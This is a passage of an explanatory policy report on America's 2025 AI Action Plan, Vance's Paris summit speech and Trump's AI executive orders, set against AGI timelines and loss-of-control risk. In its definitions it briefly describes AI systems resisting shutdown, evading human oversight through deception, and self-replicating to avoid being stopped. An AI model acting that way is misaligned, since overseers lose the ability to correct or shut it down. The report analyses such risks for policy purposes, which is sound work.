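# America's 2025 AI Action Plan on the AI race, AGI timelines and loss of control

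## What did the US government publish on AI in 2025?

The AI Action Plan is the Trump administration's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The White House published it on July 23, 2025, as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It is the longest of several texts the administration used that year to replace President Joe Biden's AI policy. The others include a speech Vice President JD Vance gave in Paris and several executive orders by President Donald Trump.

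Competition is a theme in all of these publications. America's AI Action Plan opens by stating that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and the White House compares this race to the space race. In the same months, heads of leading AI companies were predicting that AI would soon match human abilities in all areas. The plan neither makes nor disputes such a prediction.

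### The sequence of texts

On January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's 2023 order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The new policy followed over the next six months. The Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, published the text of each order.

- January 23: in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.
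- February 11: at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, as the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) has it.
- July 23: the White House released the Action Plan, one day after the 180 days ran out.
- July 23: in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), Trump told agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and for the power equipment that serves them.
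- July 23: in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), he restricted agencies to buying language models whose developers follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.
- July 23: in Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), he set up a program to help American companies sell complete packages of AI technology abroad.

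The "stack" in the title of the export order is the full set of products that a working AI service needs. Trump's order lists chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming.

Two other orders, from April 2025, deal with AI education and training for skilled trades. A later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), appeared in the Federal Register on December 16. Its first sentence again links American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains".

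### What legal force each text has

Vance promised in his speech, for instance, that the administration would ensure that companies build the most powerful AI systems in the United States with American chips. Foreign governments and companies could read such promises as signals, but the speech did not require anyone, including federal agencies, to act on them.

An executive order is a written directive from the president. It can have the force of law, but only if the president is using a power that comes from Article II of the Constitution or an act of Congress (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service). Orders mostly tell officials and agencies what to do. A second Congressional Research Service report, also titled *Executive Orders*, quotes the observation that they usually affect private individuals "only indirectly".

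The order on "woke AI" is a good example of how the government can influence AI companies indirectly. Trump told agencies which models to buy, so a company has to meet the terms only if it wants federal contracts. He did not tell companies how to build their models, and he wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private marketplace.

The orders of January and July 2025 also require agencies to carry them out consistently with existing law and only as far as Congress has provided money. Each order ends with a clause stating that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so the order itself gives an outsider no basis to sue if an agency misses a deadline.

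Executive orders are also easy to undo. As Richards explains, the president who signed an order can generally revoke or change it, and so can a later president. Biden's 2023 AI order lasted less than 15 months. He signed another, on AI infrastructure, on January 14, 2025, and Trump revoked it that July in the order on data center permits.

The Action Plan has less force than any of the orders. Each of its headings has a list titled "Recommended Policy Actions", and *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (Steakin, 2025), an ABC News report, puts the total at over 90. *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (Rubin, Damle and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's analysis, describes the plan as not formally binding, with no specific action required of federal agencies or private companies. Some items sound like commands, but they too remain recommendations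 until someone with the authority to act takes them up. One begins "Mandate that all Federal agencies ensure", and another would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen their customers.

CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, stressed in its July 2025 summary that the plan's key proposals are "just that — proposals", but added that the three orders issued the same day as the plan put some of them into effect. Those orders cover data centers, federal purchasing and exports. None deals with the plan's recommendations on testing advanced models for dangerous abilities or on research into controlling AI, so no directive backed those recommendations on the day the plan was published.

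The plan also covers only what the executive branch can do by itself. The American Action Forum argues in *The AI Action Plan* that the plan's influence will stay limited unless Congress passes legislation. This matters most for the states, because the plan's main tool against state AI laws is federal funding, which agencies would award partly based on a state's AI rules.

The plan still matters as evidence, because three senior officials put their names to it and it explains the administration's reasons at far greater length than the orders do. But its recommendations are not law, so an agency can work on a subject the plan leaves out if it has the authority and the money.

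### Who signed the plan and what is in it

Three men signed the introduction. Michael Kratsios was Assistant to the President for Science and Technology and headed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). David Sacks was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, signed in his second role as Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs. In his January order, Trump had assigned the plan to the holders of these three posts, who were to coordinate with economic, domestic policy and budget officials.

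The plan is 23 numbered pages long. It has a two-page introduction and three parts, which the White House calls pillars. The pillars contain 30 headings in total.

"Accelerate AI Innovation" is the longest part, with 15 headings and more than half of the recommendations. It first proposes that the White House budget office work with all agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also calls for retraining workers who lose jobs to AI, creating better scientific datasets, using AI more widely in government and the military, and supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. One heading covers AI control and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Under it, the White House states that the inner workings of the most advanced systems "are poorly understood".

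In the first part of "Build American AI Infrastructure," the White House calls for faster permits for data centers, federal land to put them on, a larger electric grid, more chip factories and more electricians. The remaining headings concern security: data centers that can withstand attacks by hostile states, protection of critical infrastructure, and preparation for AI system failures.

Under "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security," the White House recommends that American companies export the full technology stack to allies, and that tighter controls keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. In the same section, it recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

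The introduction also names three principles that apply throughout. AI policy should benefit American workers, and AI systems should be free of ideological bias. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a notice on the legal site Lawfare, summarizes the third as keeping malign actors from stealing American technology. Under the same principle, the White House also wrote, in very general terms, that the country must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

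### The terms of the debate

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2025 is an ordinary one a year or two later. *Compute* means the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models. The plan uses both terms. The next four terms come from the wider debate about advanced AI, and the plan does not use the first, second or fourth.

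*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The field has no universally accepted definition, and the choice of threshold can shift a forecast by years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives one of the more exact definitions. A system is "Exceptional AGI" if it performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

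*Superintelligence* lies further out. It means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

An *AGI timeline* is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, given as a date or as probabilities over several dates. Such forecasts were easy to find when the White House published its plan. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) collects several well-known examples. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI claimed that the company knew how to build AGI. In June 2025, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expected it to "begin to happen in 2030".

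*Deep Hype* questions forecasts of imminent AGI because they often follow funding cycles and competitive pressure, and because they serve to justify quick investment and light regulation. The Action Plan fits this account only partly, since it called for investment and light regulation without appealing to AGI.

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Official definitions vary in strictness. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), says the risk comes from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A model that resists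 shutdown for an hour before engineers disable it could meet the European definition but would not meet the stricter one.

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) states that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries offer a common definition clear enough to act on. California still included loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers must report under Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025.

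### Why the arrival date matters to a government

Whether a policy makes sense often depends on how much time is left before AGI. Suppose a government is considering a rule that developers must test their models for dangerous abilities before release. If it expects AGI within three years, it has little time to learn from experience and may prefer a crude rule now to a good one later. If it expects AGI around 2050, waiting is much less risky, and an early rule could burden companies for decades based on outdated knowledge.

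Export controls on chips involve a similar calculation. They slow a rival down for some years, and if AI becomes decisive in that time, the delay could be very valuable. Over several decades, the rival has time to build its own chip industry, and the sales American companies gave up matter more.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sorts policies by the AGI timeline they assume. Aggressive near-term safety requirements assume a short timeline, while a wait-and-see approach to job losses assumes a long one. Some investments are useful in either case: technical expertise inside government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their progress, and forums for international coordination. The paper recommends that decision-makers state which of their policies depend on a particular timeline and plan to revisit them as evidence comes in.

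A government that doesn't know when AGI will arrive can still prepare for it to arrive early. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise treats a wide range of dates as plausible, including some before 2030, and concludes that companies developing AI need safety measures they could put in place at short notice.

In its 2025 texts, the White House called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the AI race, but it did not say when AI might become powerful enough to decide the outcome, or whether it expected a single decisive moment at all. Trump's July orders did set administrative deadlines, giving agencies 10 days to list existing exemptions from environmental review, 90 days to set up the export program, and 120 days to issue guidance on buying language models.

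## What did Vice President Vance tell the Paris summit?

Vance gave his first foreign address as vice president on February 11, 2025, the second day of the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris. He spoke for about 15 minutes. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the summit with Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

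Vance said that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, a reference to the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. That summit had at most 100 participants and focused on the gravest risks. Macron's government had already moved away from that model, calling the Paris meeting an "action" summit and devoting it mainly to investment, innovation and wider access to AI. Vance went further. He told the leaders that people at such conferences are often "too self-conscious, too risk averse", and that AI calls for "precisely the opposite".

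### The four commitments

Roll Call's transcript has Vance making "four main points", each of them a commitment by the administration:

- American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States would be the partner of choice for foreign governments and businesses that adopt AI.
- The administration would avoid excessive regulation, which "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
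- AI would stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship. As an example of bias, Vance recalled image generators that had shown George Washington as black.
- AI would follow a "pro-worker growth path". Vance promised the world's best-trained workforce and a seat at the table for American workers in all major federal policy decisions.

Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary, treats the speech as a public look at how the new administration viewed AI. Vance said the Action Plan, then still five months away, would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". His commitments on bias and on workers reappeared in July as two of the plan's three principles.

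A critique from London Business School questioned the confidence behind the first commitment. It argued that many Americans, perhaps including Vance, believe nobody can take away their country's lead in advanced technology, even though Intel once turned down the chance to make the original iPhone's processor because it expected too little profit. The criticism fits Vance's tone better than his proposals, since he also said the American advantage needed safeguarding through domestic chip production and action against theft.

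### The argument against safety regulation

Vance spent much of the speech on regulation. He did not present his argument in order, but it has roughly these steps:

1. AI could bring a new industrial revolution, "on par with the invention of the steam engine or Bessemer steel".
2. This will happen only if innovators take risks. The United States leads because it left them free to experiment, and Vance expected it to attract over half of the roughly $700 billion that the world would spend on AI in 2028.
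3. Heavy rules deter people from taking those risks, and they hurt small firms most. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, small firms face endless compliance costs or the threat of massive fines, so some simply block European users.
4. The companies that already lead the market are often the ones demanding the strictest rules, so officials should ask whom a proposed safety rule would benefit.
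5. Holding back has a price of its own. It would affect economic growth and also the future of the political project that the American founders began.

He concluded that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

The third step has the weakest support. Besides the GDPR, Vance's main example was the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content. Neither law is about the safety of AI models. He did not discuss the rules that people concerned about advanced AI usually propose, such as requiring tests of whether the most capable models can help with biological weapons. Evidence that a broad privacy law burdens small firms is of little use for predicting the effects of a rule that would apply to a handful of very large developers.

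The fifth step is reasonable but incomplete. People do lose out when a useful technology is delayed, but whether the delay is worthwhile also depends on how likely and how severe an accident would be, and Vance offered no view on either.

### Do leading companies gain from safety rules?

Vance's suspicion of incumbents rests on the idea of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. If a mandatory safety test costs $5 million, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford it, but a startup may have to give up. The large company can then support the rule because it keeps competitors out. This is a good reason to read a company's proposals closely, but it does not show that they are bad, since the same test might also prevent a disaster. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, an option Vance did not mention.

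In *Emergency blog post*, Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who was in Paris that week, shared the worry about regulatory capture but pointed out that Big Tech was not alone in warning of serious near-term risks. He added that company leaders had little to gain from giving such warnings under this administration, yet kept doing so. In Paris, however, the companies did not press the issue very hard. CSIS reported that many had complied with safety commitments they signed in Seoul in 2024, but that on stage they talked about innovation and new products.

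Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green argued in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* that Vance's point was fundamentally about antitrust. If a few powerful companies are the problem, the government could act against their dominance directly. They noted that Vance had once called for breaking up Google, but doubted that the administration would enforce antitrust law vigorously.

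Vance's description of who wants regulation had become more accurate by September 2026, when technology executives were openly asking for it (PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) quotes his response that the requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

In the same week, however, Vance nearly dropped the charge against one of the executives, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) quotes him as saying that everyone he knew had told him Amodei was earnest and that "It's not about regulatory capture". Vance still rejected the request, now arguing that a company building "Frankenstein" should stop, or give others the tools to defend themselves. Since he reached the same conclusion without the capture argument, that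 argument may never have been his main reason.

### What the speech implies about future AI

In remarks about jobs, Vance said AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who speak of replacing workers "really miss the point".

As a forecast, this is extremely strong, because "never" covers every AI system anyone might build. Vance's evidence covers only the "most immediate applications" of AI, almost all of which he said supplement human work, in fields from law to manufacturing. Elsewhere he treated the outcome as something the government had to bring about, and promised to "fight for policies" that would make workers more productive. If the outcome depends on those policies, it is not certain, so the sentence is better read as a political promise phrased as a prediction.

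Whether the claim is compatible with AGI depends on what "replace" means. If it means only that employers stop hiring people, the two are compatible, because AGI is usually defined by what a system can do. Employers might still hire people after AGI arrives because the law requires a human or customers prefer one.

Vance's reason for optimism is harder to reconcile with AGI. He expected AI to raise wages by making workers more productive, the way good software lets an accountant handle more clients. But if software could do all of the accountant's cognitive work equally well for less money, the employer would have little reason to keep the accountant. Vance's argument works for AI well short of AGI, but he did not say whether he expected AI to stay that way, or for how long.

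The comparison with the steam engine suggests the same thing. Steam power changed the world, but it took decades to spread, and an engine could not learn a new trade. Vance also said that AI "cannot take off" until the world builds the energy infrastructure for it, which suggests that its pace depends partly on how fast power plants are built. The only dated figure in the speech is the estimate of spending in 2028, which is not a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

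Vance's speech contains no deadline, but Anthropic gave dates in its statement on the summit. It expected AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. It warned that this could bring the largest change to the global labor market in human history. Such a forecast leaves a government only a few years to prepare workers.

Critics also asked how the administration would keep its promise to workers. Brundage, who had helped build a team working on AI and jobs, wrote that no plan existed to ensure that AI would remain a tool and not replace workers. Tasioulas and colleagues listed what they thought such a plan would need, including stronger unions and incentives for AI that assists workers rather than replaces them. More than a year later, in The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026), Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School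 said that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the labor force.

### Which dangers Vance named

In the last minute of the speech, Vance said his approach did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". Brundage took this as a real concession, in some respects stronger than a leaked version of the summit's declaration. He inferred that Vance might accept very light rules aimed at the most extreme risks. That is a generous interpretation, because Vance did not say which concerns he would keep or who should deal with them, and almost any policy would be consistent with his words.

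Vance said that foreign adversaries had used AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their military intelligence and spread propaganda. He also warned that countries buying subsidized technology from such regimes were letting those regimes into their information infrastructure. China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, sat yards away during this part of the speech, according to *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a Guardian report reprinted by the Irish Examiner.

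Vance promised to protect AI and chip technology from theft. Brundage welcomed this and presumed that the promise covered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), secret algorithms and code. Vance also warned of "massive players" that might use AI to censor people or control their thoughts.

In each of these cases, the danger comes from people who misuse AI. Vance's closing story has the same premise. The day before, he had held the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty and prosperity in the right ones. A sword does nothing unless someone uses it, so the comparison doesn't cover an AI system that acts against its operator's wishes.

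Vance said nothing about loss of control, although others in Paris were discussing it. Scientists had published the first International AI Safety Report about a week earlier, Anthropic mentioned "loss of control" in its statement, and some side events focused on it. CSIS found that the leaders substantially downplayed safety in their speeches, so Vance's silence was not unusual among them.

Vance did address the subject in September 2026. He said many Americans think of Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, but "that's just not gonna happen". He gave no technical reason in the remarks reported in IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). He worried instead about careless developers and called cyberattacks the most obvious harmful use so far. Earlier that year, he told Air Force Academy graduates that humans must make decisions over life and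 death, as Lotz (2026) recalls in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*.

### The declaration the United States did not sign

The summit ended with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. China, France, India, Japan, Australia and Canada signed it. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories, though other reports give slightly lower totals.

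The US government did not immediately explain why it refused to sign the summit declaration. According to CSIS, it reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A British government spokesperson said in BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security.

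The refusal to sign is weak evidence about the administration's view of loss of control, because the declaration would have done little about that risk. The signatories pledged to make AI "safe" and "trustworthy", among other things, but their concrete steps included a public-interest AI platform and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had urged countries not to sign because it considered the text vague and unambitious.

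### How supporters and critics responded

Supporters mostly praised the change of direction. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of European-style precautionary regulation. The think tank also argued that autocratic governments will fill the void if rules weaken Western technology companies. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, saw the speech as a rebuke to the European Union, Big Tech and the Chinese Communist Party.

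Macron defended regulation at the summit. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke right after Vance, who did not stay to listen. She too emphasized action and optimism.

Tasioulas and colleagues objected mainly to Vance's unilateralism. They agreed that authoritarian misuse of AI was a danger, and argued that democracies needed a shared approach to regulation to counter it. But they did not want to return to Bletchley's agenda, and they welcomed the summit's move away from talk of existential threats. Anthropic wanted more attention to such risks and criticized the summit as a whole, rather than Vance in particular, as a "missed opportunity".

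Some governments soon moved closer to Vance's position. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the EU abandoned a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Tasioulas and colleagues linked Europe's shift to American pressure, including the threat of tariffs. The speech was at most part of the cause, since Macron and other European leaders were already hinting at simpler rules for business.

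## What do the executive orders say about dominance and risk?

Trump made AI dominance official policy in Executive Order 14179, 19 days before Vance spoke in Paris. The OECD (2026), an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, lists the order in its policy database as the "foundational" AI policy instrument of Trump's second term. Five more major AI orders followed between July and December.

### The goal of "global AI dominance"

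The policy, set out in one sentence of the Federal Register text, is to "sustain and enhance" this dominance to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

Trump did not define dominance. He defined only one term, artificial intelligence, and took the definition from an existing statute. The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people set, so it includes both spam filters and frontier models.

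Dominance could mean having the best models, the most compute or the most foreign customers. Trump named no rival and gave no way to measure success. The word "sustain" implies that the United States already dominates, so the task has no end point. Elsewhere in the order he used "leadership" as if it meant the same thing, although a country can lead a close rival by six months without dominating.

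The vagueness mattered because Trump made dominance the test for Biden's AI policies. He told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's 2023 order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way, or propose doing so. Suppose an agency had written guidelines for testing whether models can help build biological weapons. The text would allow an official to call them an obstacle because they slow companies down, or to keep them because they serve national security, one of the policy's three goals.

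Officials who share the goal can also disagree about how to reach it. Freifeld (2026) reported that when the administration withdrew a planned rule on AI chips in March 2026, a former official thought it was probably because people inside the government disagreed about how to achieve dominance and protect national security.

### What Trump revoked

Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers civil rights, privacy, immigration and jobs as well as dangerous models. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, together with 77 other orders and memoranda, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The reasons he gave there concerned diversity programs, immigration and climate policy. He first gave a reason specific to AI three days later,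 when he called existing policies "barriers to American AI innovation".

The part of Biden's order that came closest to loss of control was a definition. A "dual-use foundation model" was a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gave three examples of such risks:

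- making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

The third example is narrower than loss of control because it requires deception or obfuscation, which an AI system might not need to escape control. It is also broader because it applies even if people could easily regain control afterward. The wording does not specify whether the model itself evades control or a person uses the model to do so. Developers could not exempt a model from the definition by adding safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests.

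Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers of such models report to the government, under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial resources for national defense. Companies had to describe current and planned training runs, say who held the model weights, and explain how they protected them. Until the department set its own technical criteria, the duty applied above these thresholds:

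- 10^26 operations, meaning individual calculations, to train a model
- 10^23 operations if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences
- a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster in a single data center with very fast internal connections.

A cluster exactly at its threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at full theoretical speed, would reach the general threshold for models of 10^26 operations in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, about 11.6 days. Real training runs would take longer because they are less efficient. The cluster reports would therefore have shown the government who could train a reportable model, even before anyone had trained one.

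Companies also had to hand over the results of certain tests. Until official testing guidance existed, these included any tests they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The last item is relevant to loss of control because a model that can copy itself to other computers would be harder to shut down. This interim rule covered only tests that companies had chosen to run.

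In December 2025, Trump called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That description does not fit the reporting duty well, because the duty did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model, and it gave the government no power to stop a training run. The complaint is more plausible if it was about later rules, because Biden also asked the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on regulating models that could help with weapons of mass destruction.

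In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), to carry out the duty. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answered follow-up questions.

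Most of the order's other tasks had deadlines of a year or less, which had passed by the time Trump took office. The reporting duty was ongoing, so ending it mattered more. It would have given officials early notice of the largest training runs without requiring them to predict when AGI would arrive.

Biden did not mention AGI or an arrival date either. He referred to the "rapid speed" of AI progress and told the Energy Department to build tests that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities. He also did not describe a race. He used the word "dominant" only for companies that might shut out competitors, and he wanted to promote AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

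### Trump's six orders compared

None of Trump's six orders mentions AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. The table compares them with Biden's.

| Order | Main command | Race or dominance wording | References to time | Risks addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14110, October 2023 (Biden) | Report large training runs and test results, among many other tasks | None about countries | "Rapid speed" of progress | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control, discrimination, fraud |
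| 14179, January 2025 | Review Biden's policies and write an action plan | "Global AI dominance" | 180 days for the plan | Ideological bias |
| 14318, July 2025 | Speed up permits for large data centers | "Technological dominance" | Construction over 10 years | None from AI itself |
| 14319, July 2025 | Buy only language models that follow two principles | None | 120 days for guidance | Inaccuracy and ideological bias |
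| 14320, July 2025 | Promote exports of complete AI packages | "Continued technological dominance" | "For decades to come" | Dependence on adversaries' AI |
| 14363, November 2025 | Build an AI platform for scientific research | "Race for global technology dominance" | 60 to 270 days, then yearly reports | Cyberattacks and unauthorized access |
| 14365, December 2025 | Challenge state AI laws and restrict some funding | "Race with adversaries for supremacy" | "Earliest days" of a revolution | Harm to children, censorship, copyright violations |

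Dominance appears in five of the six orders, but its meaning varies by subject. In the data center order, it mostly concerns industry. Trump wanted to "vault the United States further into the lead" in critical manufacturing and technology. The Federal Register text offers faster reviews and possible financial support to projects with at least $500 million in investment or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand.

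In the export order, dominance depends on whether other countries use American AI. Trump wrote, according to the Federal Register, that the United States must lead in frontier AI and also ensure that the world adopts American technologies, standards and "governance models". By that standard, the United States could fall short if most foreign governments used Chinese systems, even if an American company had built the world's best model. The order offers loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance to help sell American AI packages abroad.

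The November order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), launched a program to speed up science with AI. Trump promised that the program would further "technological dominance" and, in the same sentence, "secure energy dominance". The second phrase suggests that the administration often uses "dominance" to mean national strength in general, so the word is weak evidence that anyone had a decisive AI breakthrough in mind.

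Only the last two orders describe a race. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to speed AI-driven research* (2025) reasonably connected the Genesis Mission to a race to stay ahead of China, but Trump did not name China in any of the six orders, though he wrote of "adversaries" in two. The wording grows more competitive over the year, from leadership in January to "supremacy" in December. This may only reflect the orders' subjects, since the White House had already described AI as a race in the July plan.

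The orders are more consistent in omitting loss of control. The omission means little in the data center order, which is about environmental permits, but it is more revealing in three of the others.

The first is the order on "woke AI", the only one that sets standards for how models behave. Its truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Honest models would be easier to supervise, but the principle covers what a model tells users about the world, not whether it hides its own actions from its operators. In the Federal Register text, Trump calls diversity, equity and inclusion an "existential threat to reliable AI", using a phrase that usually refers to human extinction in debates about AI.

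In the Genesis order, Trump told the Energy Department to provide AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research, along with tools for "autonomous" experiments and manufacturing. He also required cybersecurity measures, protection of classified data and strict vetting of users, all of which guard against people who might steal or misuse the system. The order includes no instructions for supervising the agents or stopping an experiment they had started.

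The December order could weaken state AI laws. Trump signed it on December 11 and told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge those laws in court. The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" laws, including any that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband money (Federal Register, 2025). The only state law Trump described was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, but officials could try to apply the disclosure category to California's Senate Bill 53, which requires reports of loss-of-control incidents. Trump exempted state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and government purchasing from the federal preemption he wanted Congress to enact, but not laws on frontier AI safety.

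Trump did leave open a possible federal replacement. His order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The order does not specify what companies would have to report, so the standard could cover dangerous abilities, as Biden's did, or only something as modest as the source of training data.

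The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in focus from AI safety under Biden to AI security under Trump, which continued in a June 2026 order on cybersecurity and model testing. Safety here includes making AI act in line with human values, while security means protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. The 2025 orders broadly fit that description, although Biden's order also dealt extensively with security.

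### Does the Manhattan Project comparison imply a deadline?

In the Genesis order, Trump called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the American program that built the first atomic bombs. He was comparing the effort to the project, although Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* took him to be comparing the AI race itself to it. His comparison only suggests how hard the country should work. Comparing the races could suggest that a rival is close to a decisive weapon, as American scientists feared Germany was.

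Trump also had a simpler reason to bring up the project. He was putting the Energy Department in charge of the Genesis Mission, and he noted that the project was a basis for founding the department and its national laboratories.

The Genesis Mission has no clear endpoint, unlike the Manhattan Project, which had a single product and whose managers could tell when they had succeeded. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear energy and biotechnology, and must update the list every year. Within 270 days, by August 21, 2026, the department had to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge, if funding allowed. These deadlines are for building a research tool, and none depends on how capable AI becomes or on what a rival achieves.

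The other references to time are no more specific. In the December order, Trump wrote that the country was still in the "earliest days" of the AI revolution. This is compatible with AGI by 2027, since an early stage can be short, though it might also suggest a long contest. The claim in the export order that AI will shape growth and security "for decades to come" is also compatible with AGI by 2027, because a technology that arrives within two years can still shape the decades after it.

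## What race does the Action Plan describe?

Unlike the executive orders, the Action Plan partly explains what the winner of the AI race would gain. According to the White House, "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" will set global AI standards and receive "broad economic and military benefits". This also suggests that winning roughly means having the largest AI ecosystem.

### Who is racing, and how to measure success

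The Action Plan's introduction sets "the United States and its allies" against "our competitors", without naming any. The plan first mentions China on page 4, where the White House recommends that CAISI check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. Page 14 contrasts China's rapid expansion of its electricity capacity with the stagnation of American capacity since the 1970s. The only heading about China, on page 20, is about countering its influence in international bodies. Elsewhere the plan calls the rivals "adversaries" or "countries of concern".

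Sacks, one of the three signatories, was more direct at a conference in Washington on June 10, 2025. He called China the biggest competitor and said no other nation could "really compete with us", according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*. He also said winning had three parts: better innovation, the most infrastructure and the largest ecosystem. The plan's three pillars follow that list closely.

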